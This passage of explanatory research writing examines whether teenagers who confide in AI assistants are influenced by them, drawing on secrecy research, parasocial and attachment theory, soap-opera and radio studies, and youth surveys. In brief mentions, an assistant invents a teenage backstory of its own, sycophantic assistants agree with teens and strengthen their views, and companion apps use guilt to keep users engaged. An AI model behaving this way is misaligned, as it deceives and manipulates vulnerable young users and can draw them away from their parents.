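Most teenagers have more than one confidant. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* describes a large survey of 12- to 19-year-olds in which 67% had confided secrets to best friends and 60% to family members, including 27% to mothers and 17% to fathers. About a third had a secret they had never told anyone. The subject of a secret, such as a crush, a theft or a quarrel at home, did not predict whether they had shared it. The quality of their relationships seemed to matter more.

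Telling one person may be enough to make a secret easier to bear. The same chapter reports a study of 278 Dutch adolescents. Those who kept a secret from everyone became lonelier and more depressed over time, while those who told someone during the study had fewer problems six months later. The adolescents chose whether to tell, so those who did may already have felt better or had kinder friends.

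Friends, unlike parents, usually confide in return. When one person reveals something, the other tends to like them more and to reveal something too. This *reciprocity* gives both something to lose, since each now knows a secret of the other's. Reciprocity is weaker between parents and children, and generally should be. A mother who keeps bringing her own troubles to her daughter can distress her, though at least one study found that adolescents felt closer to a parent who relied on them.

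Friends can also betray a secret or take offence. A teenager who feels betrayed may stop confiding in a friend or end the friendship, while breaking with a parent is much harder. If she wants to keep her friend, one of them has to apologise and the other has to accept the apology. She gets no practice at this with an assistant, because she cannot hurt it.

Some friends spend much of their time together going over the same problems and dwelling on how bad they feel. The psychologist Amanda Rose called this *co-rumination* in a 2002 paper on the friendships of girls and boys. She found that young people who did it more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Talking this way could produce both, since friends show that they care about each other while they keep thinking about their problems. But unhappy teenagers also have more problems to talk about, so some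 of the low mood may come first.

### What an assistant can supply

An assistant meets several of the conditions under which teenagers confide. It responds at once to whatever they type, rarely sounds shocked, and cannot ground them.

A chat assistant cannot confide in return, because it has no life outside the chat to describe and no secrets to risk sharing. It can pretend to, as in the workshop reply where it invented a jealous friend from its own teenage years. If a friend's confidences create closeness because they show trust, invented ones should do so only for a teenager who believes them or does not mind that they are false. An assistant also needs nothing from the teenager, who never has to comfort it or remember its birthday, and who can be rude to it one day and carry on as before the next.

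This one-sidedness does not rule out influence, because confiding in parents is one-sided too. But parents have authority over a teenager and years of shared life with her, and an assistant has neither. Like a parent, it gives support without receiving any, and like a friend, it has no power over the teenager. An assistant should have little influence if influence depends on reciprocity or authority, but it could have a good deal if responsive listening is enough. The family studies cannot settle this, because warm parents usually have authority as well.

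An assistant could easily join a teenager in dwelling on problems, which is one part of co-rumination. A friend eventually gets bored, changes the subject or has to go to bed, but the assistant will discuss the brother's driving for as long as the girl keeps typing. A sycophantic assistant might agree each time that things are as bad as she fears. But an assistant brings no troubles of its own, and its developer can train it to move on to what she might do next.

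### Displacement and rehearsal

On the night of the drive home, the girl tells an assistant what happened. She is afraid she will never see her friend again if her mother finds out. Either of two patterns could follow.

In *displacement*, she tells the assistant and never tells her mother. The assistant is sympathetic and suggests that she refuse the next lift, and she feels better. At breakfast her mother asks how the evening was, and she says it was fine. Her mother cannot offer her another way home because she does not know her daughter needs one. Next time the girl goes to the assistant sooner, and after a few months of short answers her mother asks less. If the assistant suggested that she was old enough to handle the matter herself, nobody at home has had a chance to disagree.

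In *rehearsal*, she practises with the assistant and then tells her mother. She asks how to begin, and the assistant plays an angry mother while she tries out openings. She decides to ask for a lift next Saturday first and then explain why. Teenagers already use friends this way. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* suggests that telling a friend lets them explore what telling a parent would be like, and that the friend's advice can confirm or correct their fears. In this pattern, her mother has the final say and may reject whatever the assistant proposed.

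One pattern can turn into the other. If her mother listens and agrees to collect her, the girl has a reason to go to her directly next time. But if her mother bans the friend for good, the girl may not try again, even though the rehearsal succeeded.

It is also unclear how much relief a teenager would get from confiding in an assistant instead of a person. The Dutch adolescents who benefited from telling a secret had told a person. If the relief comes from putting a fear into words, an assistant might help almost as much. If it comes from knowing that another person knows and still likes her, a secret she has told only to an assistant may affect her much like one she has told nobody.

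If a single survey found that teenagers who confide in assistants tell their parents less, we could not tell whether assistants caused this or whether having cold parents led to both. Comparisons between families can mislead in this way. Kapetanovic and colleagues found less delinquency in families where parents asked more questions, but when parents asked more than they usually did, their children's delinquency did not change.

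Researchers would need to follow individual problems. Each evening, teenagers could list what was bothering them, whom they had told, in what order, and how each listener had reacted. Parents would have to answer separately about what they had heard, because they often overestimate what they know, according to the overview of the Swedish cohort.

Even these diaries could mislead. Suppose the girl has 40 worries in a term and takes the 20 most embarrassing to the assistant. She tells her mother 4 of those 20 and 10 of the other 20, so the assistant seems to be displacing her mother. But if, without the assistant, she would have told her mother only 2 of the embarrassing worries, it has doubled the number her mother hears.

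An experiment could deal with this by randomly choosing the months when each teenager has access to an assistant. If confiding in the assistant displaces confiding in parents, parents should hear about fewer problems from the months with access. If it serves as rehearsal, they should hear about more. The researchers would have to keep counting the problems parents hear about for some weeks after each month, since a teenager may need that long to work up to telling a parent. They would also have to look at each teenager separately, because if half tell their parents more and half tell them less, the average could show no change.

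## What earlier media did to attachments and values

Teenagers felt close to people in films and on radio and television long before chat assistants existed. They could not confide in those people, so research on these media offers evidence only by analogy about whether confiding gives the listener influence. But it offers better evidence about cause and effect than most family studies do, because researchers have compared places that received a programme with places that did not.

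### Bonds with people on screen

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl published an article on why viewers feel they know the people they see on television. A presenter looks into the camera and chats as though the viewer were answering, and the viewer tends to respond as the presenter seems to expect. Horton and Wohl called this *parasocial interaction*. Over many programmes it can become a *parasocial relationship*, a felt bond with a media figure who does not know the viewer exists.

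*Parasoziale Interaktion* (Hippel, 2003), a close reading of Horton and Wohl's article, explains that the decisive difference between these bonds and ordinary relationships is the lack of reciprocity. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer but cannot change them, and the presenter doesn't know how they react. Hippel adds that Horton and Wohl, who are often misread on this point, thought these bonds normal and expected them to replace friendships only in extreme cases.

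Gleason, Theran and Newberg (2017), in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence*, surveyed 168 ninth-graders, about 15 years old on average, at a suburban high school in the north-eastern United States. Of these, 153 named a celebrity of their own sex whom they were fond of, usually an actor. The researchers asked how they liked to think of this person. Of the 144 who answered, 61% imagined a relationship, either with some kind of friend or sibling (28%) or with an authority figure such as a teacher or role model (33%). The other 39% thought of the person as just a celebrity. Boys imagined a relationship more often than girls (76% against 54%), and more than half of the boys imagined an authority figure.

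The 61% may be too high because the printed choices were sister or brother, best friend, parent, teacher, babysitter and "other", and pupils who saw a celebrity only as a celebrity had to write that in. The bonds were also fairly mild. On a five-point scale of involvement, pupils who imagined a relationship averaged about 2.9 and the rest 2.4. Stronger feelings were associated with admiring the celebrity's personality, but not with admiring looks or talent.

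Gleason and colleagues asked pupils how often they thought about the advice a celebrity would give them if they had a problem. A chat assistant can actually give them that advice. The researchers suggest that teenagers may use celebrities as role models while they work out who they are, but they surveyed the pupils only once and did not measure their values.

*Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* cites research in which children were more likely to learn an academic lesson from a character they knew than from a stranger. Grusec and Goodnow distinguish between understanding a message and accepting it, and this research offers some evidence only that familiarity helps children understand.

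### Whether an assistant is a parasocial figure

Ten years after Horton and Wohl's article, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by rephrasing whatever the user typed. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) recount in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people felt ELIZA truly understood them and asked for time alone with it. Today's assistants can also give advice and draw on earlier conversations, and researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" still describes users' bond with them.

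Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025 and defined it to include bonds with an AI. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that applying the word to AI is a mistake. In Horton and Wohl's account, a parasocial bond is one-sided, the performer controls it, and it cannot develop on both sides. In a conversation with an AI, each turn depends on the one before, the user helps steer, and the program can adapt to the user over time. Some users also feel responsible for their AI, whereas viewers can switch off a television without owing anyone anything.

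Banks holds that reciprocity requires only that each party's actions depend on the other's. Critics might object that a user's relationship with a machine is unequal, or that the user only imagines the machine's feelings. Banks replies that parents and children are unequal too, and that people read feelings into their dogs without anyone calling the relationship parasocial.

Smith and colleagues accept that people and chatbots influence each other, but think they do so very unevenly. A user can change what a chatbot writes, but not the underlying model. If a girl persuades her mother that 15-year-olds should choose their own friends, her mother may also treat the girl's younger brother differently. If she persuades an assistant, it may save a note about her, but it will answer the next teenager as it did before unless the developer trains it on such conversations. Smith and colleagues also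 describe chatbots as forgetful, which is less true now that assistants can use past conversations.

Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed research on the question and warned that researchers often misread the concept of parasocial interaction when they apply it to interactive programs. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) keeps the term "parasocial" on the grounds that exchanges with an AI remain fundamentally unequal because it has no inner life. The disagreement is partly over what to classify, since Banks looks at how the exchange works, while those who keep the term put more weight on whether the AI has an inner life.

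How the exchange works probably matters more for a teenager's values. She cannot change the mind of a mother in a soap opera, so television can only pull her towards what it shows. If she argues with a chat assistant, a sycophantic one will come to agree with her and give her better arguments for her own view. It therefore seems clearer to use "parasocial" only for figures who cannot respond to her.

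### Attachment theory and the case for a new term

Attachment theory offers a rival description. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed it to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers, and later psychologists extended it to friends, partners and pets. People try to stay close to an *attachment figure*, and separation distresses them. They use the figure as a *safe haven*, where they go for comfort, and as a *secure base*, which gives them the confidence to explore.

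Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, asked 56 Chinese adults who had used AI whether it served attachment functions for them. They counted 52% as seeking closeness to AI, but this included anyone who chose AI on at least one of two questions. They then developed a questionnaire about how much people crave reassurance from AI and how much they keep their distance from it. They caution that it may be hasty to speak of attachment, because an AI cannot abandon or hug anyone.

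De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment, though the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. Attachment theory seems to fit general assistants less well. In research De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. Replika users also grieved more when the company removed erotic role-play than ChatGPT users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.

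Attachment theory also suggests that displacement is more likely when an assistant is only a safe haven. If the assistant is also a secure base, confiding in it should serve as rehearsal and make a teenager readier to talk to other people. The assistant's own leaning should then matter less.

Some companion apps also appeal to the user's wish to look after someone. De Freitas cites an audit of five apps, all of which used tactics such as guilt when people tried to leave, and these tactics kept people talking longer. A teenager might also agree with an app out of guilt, though according to self-determination theory, such agreement should fade.

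*Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* proposes a new term, "interactive parasociality", for a bond in which the user perceives a reciprocity that does not exist. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, treat bonds with companion apps as a distinct form and identify three things that make them feel reciprocal: the program responds to what the user has just said, it carries a history from one conversation to the next, and it seems to be someone. A general assistant does the first and increasingly the second. How much it seems to be someone depends largely on whether it writes in a relational style.

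This division is more useful than a new label because an experimenter could switch off memory or friendliness separately and see which one changes a teenager's mind. It also suggests that reminding teenagers they are talking to a machine may achieve little. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. In these posts, users who knew that a companion was artificial still described guilt and grief.

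### Soap operas, cable television and radio drama

People choose what they watch, so a link between a programme and its viewers' values may only show who likes the programme. Some of the best studies avoid this problem by comparing places that a broadcast reached earlier with places it reached later.

Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and about three by 1991. During much of that period, the Globo network, whose evening soap operas drew huge audiences, was extending its signal across the country. In these *telenovelas*, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

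In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared women in areas of Brazil that the television network Globo had reached with women in areas it had not. Access to Globo reduced births by about 5%, from roughly 100 to 95 a year per 1,000 women, and the effect was stronger among poorer women. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name their children after current telenovela characters, and the arrival of a rival network that relied on imported programmes did not reduce births. These findings suggest that the telenovelas, rather than television in general, led women to have fewer children. However, the study measured births, not how many children women wanted, and some may have wanted small families already.

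*The Power of TV* (2009), by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, measured attitudes directly, using interviews from 2001 to 2003 with women in 180 Indian villages. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during those years. Popular cable programmes showed city women who had more education and freedom than most village women. After cable arrived, women found it less acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, were less likely to prefer a son and reported more say in household decisions. Within two years, the gap between rural and urban attitudes and behaviour had narrowed by 45% to 70%.

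These are large effects. Before cable arrived, the villages that got it had not been changing faster than the others, which makes it more likely that cable was the cause. Some women may have learned from television which answers sound modern and given those to the interviewer, but the women also had fewer children, which is harder to explain this way.

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran an experiment with about 500 people in Rwanda, published in 2009 as *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*. For a year, groups of listeners in randomly chosen communities heard a radio drama about two villages in conflict, while groups in matched communities heard one about health. The drama about conflict did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, for instance about what causes violence. But it did change their sense of what people in their community should do, such as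 whether parents should tell their children to marry within their own group.

The drama also affected behaviour. At the end of the study, each community received a set of recordings and had to decide how to look after it. Those who had heard the control programme tended to leave this to a local leader, while those who had heard the drama about conflict argued more and were more likely to share the responsibility. They seem to have become readier to disagree in public without first changing their private convictions. A teenager who confides in a chat assistant may therefore start to act on a new idea of what is normal long before she holds a new value, and may go back to her old behaviour if that idea changes again.

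MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, the only one of these programmes made for teenagers, has produced the most disputed result. The series began in 2009 and followed real American girls through pregnancy and early motherhood. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated that it reduced births to teenagers by 4.3% over the next year and a half, about a quarter of the total fall in that period. Because the series started everywhere at once, they compared areas where MTV was already popular with areas where it was not. They also found that interest in the programme was associated with more internet searches and tweets about birth control and abortion.

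David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner disputed this in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). The result disappeared when they allowed birth rates to follow different trends in areas with different ethnic make-up or unemployment. Kearney and Levine's method also found an "effect" years before the programme existed, which suggests that teenage births were already falling faster where MTV was popular. Kearney and Levine defended their result, but the early effect is a serious problem for it. The searches still suggest that some viewers looked for information.

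Chat assistants also quickly became available across most of the world. Anyone who compares teenagers' values before and after ChatGPT, or between places where it is more and less popular, will face the same difficulty as Kearney and Levine. Introducing a feature such as memory in randomly chosen regions first would help.

### Cultivation theory

From the late 1960s the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that television influences people mainly through repetition. According to his *cultivation theory*, people who watch a lot of television for years come to see the real world as more like what they watch. For example, crime is far more common in television drama than in most viewers' lives, so heavy viewers should overestimate their risk of becoming victims and trust strangers less.

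Most tests of the theory are surveys that compare heavy and light viewers. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) pooled five decades of this research in *Television, Continuity, and Change* and found an average correlation of about 0.11 between viewing and television-like beliefs. That corresponds to about 1% of the differences between people in those beliefs, compared with about 9% for the correlation between parents' and children's attitudes. If scores follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier-viewing half would be in the top half for television-like beliefs, compared with 47% of the lighter-viewing half.

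Even this small link may not be an effect of television. People who are ill, poor or afraid to go out may watch more because they are at home. When the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed Gerbner's data in 1980, most of the association vanished once he controlled for several characteristics together, and people who never watched television were more fearful than light viewers. Gerbner's defenders reply that almost everyone grows up with television's stories, including people who watch little, so comparing heavy and light viewers will miss most of its influence. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

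Cultivation is the closest precedent for the idea that an assistant could shift teenagers' values through a slight leaning in hundreds of replies. Gerbner and his colleagues also described *mainstreaming*, in which heavy viewers from different backgrounds hold more similar views than light viewers from those backgrounds. If assistants had this effect, the gap in views on obedience between teenagers from strict and permissive homes would be smaller among those who confided a lot than among those who confided little. A researcher who looked only at the average could miss this, because teenagers from strict homes and those from permissive homes would have moved in opposite directions.

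### Other listeners and the family

Television and radio can change attitudes and behaviour, but apart from the Indian result, most of these effects are modest. A change in one group's attitudes over two years is also not the same as a lasting change in one person's values.

Part of the effect seems to depend on knowing that others are listening too. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019), Eric Arias tested this in a Mexican community with a radio drama about violence against women. He found no evidence that the drama persuaded people who heard it privately, but it increased rejection of such violence among people who knew their neighbours were hearing it too. The study covered a single community, though its result fits Paluck's study, in which listeners heard a radio drama together.

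Talking about a programme at home can change what teenagers take from it. In 2003 Rebecca Collins and colleagues published a survey of 506 American teenagers who regularly watched the comedy *Friends*. The survey followed an episode in which a character became pregnant although she and her partner had used a condom. Teenagers who had watched the episode with an adult or discussed it with one were more likely to remember that condoms usually work. A review of 57 studies by Kevin Collier and colleagues (2016) found that children and teenagers whose parents discussed media with them were slightly less aggressive and slightly less likely to use drugs or alcohol. Parents who do this may also differ from others in other ways, so discussion may not explain the whole difference.

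Discussion does not always help. In eastern Congo, Paluck compared a radio drama about conflict with the same drama followed by a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. People in the talk show areas did discuss it more, but they also became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked, because talking had reminded them of their grievances. A family that discusses an assistant's advice might likewise end up more divided.

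A parent in the next room might overhear a soap opera and disagree with it aloud, but parents don't hear what a teenager types to a chat assistant, so they have few chances to discuss it. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, examined posts about young people's use of AI for companionship in Reddit communities for parents. Of these posts, 39% described restricting use and 37% supervising it, but only 3% described joining in. Berkane and colleagues point out that complaining to an AI about a fight with a friend leaves no trace that a parent would notice, unlike hours of late-night use.

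### How a private conversation differs

Suppose the girl whose parents dislike her friend sees a television drama about a daughter who defies her parents, and also asks an assistant what to do. The conversation differs from the drama in several ways that could make it more or less influential:

- The assistant replies to her own problem, at the moment when she has to decide. This should strengthen its influence, because she doesn't have to work out whether a character's situation is like hers.
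- She can argue back. If she has to answer good objections, she may end up with reasons of her own, which should make any change last longer. If the assistant simply gives in, it is less likely to change her mind.
- She reads the reply alone. This should weaken its effect on her sense of what is normal, since she does not see her classmates reading the same thing. The effect could return if the assistant tells her what most people her age do, or if her friends compare the answers they get.
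- Her parents do not hear the advice, so they cannot dispute it. This should strengthen its influence.
- An assistant has no life for her to copy. Brazilian viewers could see what a small family looked like, week after week, in the lives of characters they admired. An assistant can describe such a life but does not live one, which should weaken its influence. A companion app that plays a character could recover some of this.
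- Its ideas are less likely to be new to her. Cable television showed Indian villagers a way of life that many of them had rarely seen, whereas most teenagers with a phone have already met plenty of people who defy their parents. This should weaken the effect for most of them, though less for a teenager from a sheltered home.
- It can remember her and write to her as a friend. Both should strengthen its influence if closeness makes her want to agree, but a friendly manner may do no more than make the conversation pleasant. A controlled experiment on relational style offers a more direct test than any comparison with television.
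- It gives different teenagers different answers, whereas viewers of a telenovela all saw the same small families. This should weaken any shift across a whole generation, unless the answers share a leaning.

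## Surveys and follow-up studies of teenagers who confide

Depending on the survey, between one in eight and three in five young Americans have turned to AI with their feelings. These surveys are mainly evidence about whether teenagers habitually confide in assistants, which is the first step in the argument. Some also show which teenagers do it most. A few studies have followed the same people over time, which gives some idea of whether confiding comes before or after a teenager's troubles.

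### Six surveys and what they asked

Four of the main surveys are American. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers and their parents. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) summarises a survey published in the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics* in June 2026. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a charity that advises families on media, is based on a sample, although its full title includes the word "census". *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, reports a survey of pupils in schools the charity works with.

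The other two cover several countries. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) compares Brazil, France and the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by the polling company Gallup. In the table, quotation marks show a survey's exact wording, and the other entries follow the publisher's description.

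| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 25 September to 9 October 2025; 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots" to "get emotional support or advice"? | 18% of chatbot users; 12% of all teenagers |
| RAND | November 2025; 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Use of AI chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
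| Common Sense Media | 18 to 26 March 2026; 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 | "How often do you use AI for" "discussing your feelings or personal problems"? | At least once: 37% of AI users; about 32% of all children |
| The Jed Foundation | October 2025 to April 2026; more than 5,500 American middle- and high-school pupils | Use of AI when feeling sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| Bickham and colleagues | November to December 2025; about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | How often they use chatbots to express thoughts and feelings | Often or almost always: 31% in the United States, 34% in Brazil, 14% in France |
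| Gallup, as Gault reports it | Published November 2026; more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Whether they had asked AI for advice or used it as a companion | Advice 68%; companion 33% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the percentages cover only young people who use AI. McClain and colleagues found that 18% of teenagers who use chatbots had sought emotional support or advice from one. Since 64% of teenagers used chatbots, this is 12% of all teenagers. Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use AI had discussed feelings or problems with it. These users make up 86% of all children in the survey, so the share of all children is about 32%.

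That leaves 12% in McClain and colleagues' survey and 32% in Common Sense Media's. The gap is wider when comparing teenagers of the same ages, because Common Sense Media included children as young as 9, who confide less. Its results by age imply that nearly 40% of 13- to 17-year-olds had discussed feelings or problems with AI, about three times the share that McClain and colleagues had found at the same ages six months earlier.

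The surveys' different definitions of AI explain little of the difference in their results. McClain and colleagues asked only about chatbots, while Common Sense Media also included other uses, such as the AI summaries in search results. But about 90% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey used some form of AI, and if 18% of those users had confided, they would still be only 16% of all the teenagers surveyed.

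The wording probably matters more. If the girl whose parents dislike her friend asks an assistant whether she has to obey them, she is discussing a personal problem, but she might not call it emotional support. The answer choices also differed. McClain and colleagues offered yes or no, while Common Sense Media asked how often. Of its 37%, 14 percentage points were children who discussed such things with AI less than once a month. A teenager who had done so twice in a year could easily choose that answer, but might say no to a yes-or-no question.

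Confiding may also have become more common in the months between the two surveys. RAND reports a rise from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, but according to PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, the earlier survey took place in February and March 2025, about nine months before the later one. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise of six percentage points in samples of this size. However, the researchers recruited from different panels (groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys regularly), and this change may account for some of the rise. The 19.2% also includes people aged 18 to 21, who used chatbots this way more than younger respondents did, so the figure for 12- to 17-year-olds must be lower.

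The Jed Foundation's figure is the highest of the American ones, perhaps because teenagers can use AI when stressed without talking about the stress. NPR interviewed a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed, which is not confiding. It also interviewed a 15-year-old who did confide, repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK because he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test. The foundation's sample may also be unusual, since all the pupils were in schools or districts enrolled in its programmes, and a school may well enrol because it is worried about its pupils' mental health.

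Bickham and colleagues found that 31% of American chatbot users often or almost always used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 13% of AI users discussed feelings or problems with AI at least once a week. These results may be compatible, because "often" has no fixed meaning and a teenager might choose it for something she does once a month.

The way researchers recruit participants may also affect the results. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026), where Bickham works, warned participants in its questionnaire that they would not be paid if they failed checks for bots and careless answers. Paid online volunteers may be unusually comfortable with technology. McClain and colleagues reduced this problem by using a panel recruited from random samples of addresses. But in 449 of the 2,067 eligible households, the parent did not agree to let the researchers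 contact the teenager. If strict parents refused more often, the survey missed some of the teenagers who might have the most reason to confide outside the family.

The Gallup figures cover an even broader range of uses. The 68% who had asked AI for advice may include people who wanted a recipe as well as people deciding whether to end a relationship.

None of these headline figures separates chat assistants from companion apps. McClain and colleagues, like RAND, gave both ChatGPT and Character.AI as examples of chatbots. Most of the use probably involves general assistants, since 40% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey named ChatGPT as the AI they used most and another 24% named a Google product. The research company Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used AI for their mental health. Of those, 69% had used tools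 not designed for that purpose.

How often teenagers confide in AI is a better guide to habit than whether they have ever done it. In Common Sense Media's survey, 5% of AI users discussed feelings or problems with AI every day and another 8% did so every week. Together, these groups make up about 11% of all children. If monthly use counts as a habit, the share is about 20%. In RAND's survey, 43% of those who sought such advice did so at least monthly, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. So the share of young Americans who habitually confide in AI could be anywhere from under a tenth to a fifth. These figures depend on what teenagers remember and are willing to admit, which is one reason to compare them with records of what they type.

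### Whom they would tell first

Far fewer children would turn to a chatbot first. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would "ask or chat with first" about feelings or personal problems if given the choice, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. Another 5% said they would tell no one.

About 32% of children have confided in AI at least once, but only 5% would go to it first. Children who would go to AI first make up at most about one in six of those who have confided in it. The 5% represents about 60 children, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

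The question was about what children would prefer, which may not be what they do. The girl might prefer to tell her aunt but write to an assistant because her aunt is asleep at 11:30 at night. The share who go to a chatbot first could therefore be higher than 5%. Children also took the survey through their parents, and some may have thought "a trusted adult" was the answer their parents wanted.

Unhappy children are more likely to turn to a chatbot first. Among those who rated their happiness 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would do so, compared with 2% of those who rated it 9 or 10. Fewer than a fifth of children gave a rating of 6 or lower, but they may account for about half of those who would turn to a chatbot first. The share was also higher among children who often felt lonely (14%) than among those who hardly ever or never did (3%). Most of the unhappy and lonely children would still go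 to a person.

Whom children would ask first also depends on the topic. For help with schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot first, compared with 12% for questions about their health or body and again only 5% for decisions about their future or goals. For those decisions, 75% would go to an adult, although 49% of AI users had already asked AI for advice on them. Children therefore seem more willing to go first to a chatbot for information than for guidance on their feelings or the direction of their lives, where an assistant's leaning toward particular values would matter more.

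Of the children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 25% agreed that it sometimes understands them better than most people do, compared with 3% of AI users who had never done so. That 25% is about 8% of all children, more than the 5% who would go to a chatbot first. A child may feel that AI understands them better than most people do and still prefer to talk to a parent.

RAND found that 63% of users had told nobody that they used a chatbot for this kind of advice. They may still have confided in someone about the problem itself. A girl could tell her mother about a quarrel without mentioning that she had already discussed it with ChatGPT. In the three countries that Bickham and colleagues surveyed, more than half of the teenagers had also sought advice from parents or peers on the same topics they took to AI.

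Most teenagers who confide in an assistant probably weigh its advice against what other people tell them. A teenager who turns to an assistant after talking to other people can still be influenced by it, particularly if it settles a disagreement between her mother and her best friend. But the concern that one program will replace the people around a teenager applies most directly to the few who would go to it first.

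### Who confides most

Common Sense Media's survey found that, among young AI users, older ones were more likely to have discussed feelings or problems with it. The share was 29% at ages 9 to 12, 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 to 17. The Jed Foundation, however, found that middle-school pupils were more likely than high-school pupils to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely. Its broader question or its unusual sample of schools might explain the difference. If confiding does increase with age, teenagers do more of it as they approach the years when, according to the impressionable years hypothesis, their attitudes are most open to change.

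The surveys found different gender patterns. RAND found that girls and women used chatbots for mental health advice more than boys and men did. In Common Sense Media's survey, 37% of both boys and girls who used AI had discussed feelings or problems with it. But Bickham and colleagues found that American boys used chatbots to express emotions more than girls did, and that 46% of boys saw chatbots as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls. Boys may be more willing to call a chatbot a friend, and girls more willing to say they sought help, but the surveys did not test this.

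Income seems to matter more. Among AI users in Common Sense Media's survey, 49% of children from households with incomes under $50,000 had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 28% of those from households with $100,000 or more. Poorer families may find counselling harder to afford, and poorer parents may also object less to AI. McClain and colleagues found that 30% of parents with incomes under $30,000 would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 18% of parents with $75,000 or more. Such acceptance could make teenagers from poorer homes more willing to confide in AI, or only more willing to admit it.

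McClain and colleagues also found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. In Common Sense Media's survey, by contrast, 45% of Hispanic children who used AI had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 37% of Black and 35% of White users. Both surveys had small samples of Black and Hispanic teenagers, so it is too early to say which group confides most.

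Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. French chatbot users were less than half as likely as American or Brazilian users to often express thoughts and feelings to chatbots. Gault reports that in the Gallup survey, almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI every day, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. If heavier use generally goes with more confiding, assistants could have the most influence in countries that researchers have studied less.

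In the survey by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, 65% said they turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who had not known that they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI for their mental health. But RAND found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots for it. Some teenagers probably turn to AI because nobody else will help them, and others because they are distressed enough to seek help wherever they can.

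### Loneliness and distress

Young people who confide in AI tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Among children who found it hard to make friends, 48% had done so, compared with 31% of other children. Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The Jed Foundation found that pupils who used AI for emotional support or companionship had worse mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts.

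Common Sense Media's percentages imply that about 55% of the AI users who had confided felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with about 40% of those who had not. Such figures do not show that AI makes anyone lonely. They would be the same if confiding had no effect on loneliness, 46% of children were already lonely, and 45% of the lonely children confided, compared with 31% of the others. Researchers call this *reverse causation*, meaning that the supposed effect is really the cause. A third factor, such as bullying at school, could also lead to both the loneliness and the confiding.

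The Jed Foundation's result about suicidal thoughts is especially hard to interpret because the foundation asked about students' history, and some may have had these thoughts before they used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that it is unclear whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI.

Even without knowing the cause, adults can treat the habit as a possible sign of distress. The University of Ottawa reports a study that found a similar link, with the same uncertainty about its cause. Tracy Vaillancourt, a professor there who studies young people's mental health, suggests adults ask young people whether they use AI and why.

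### Studies that follow people over time

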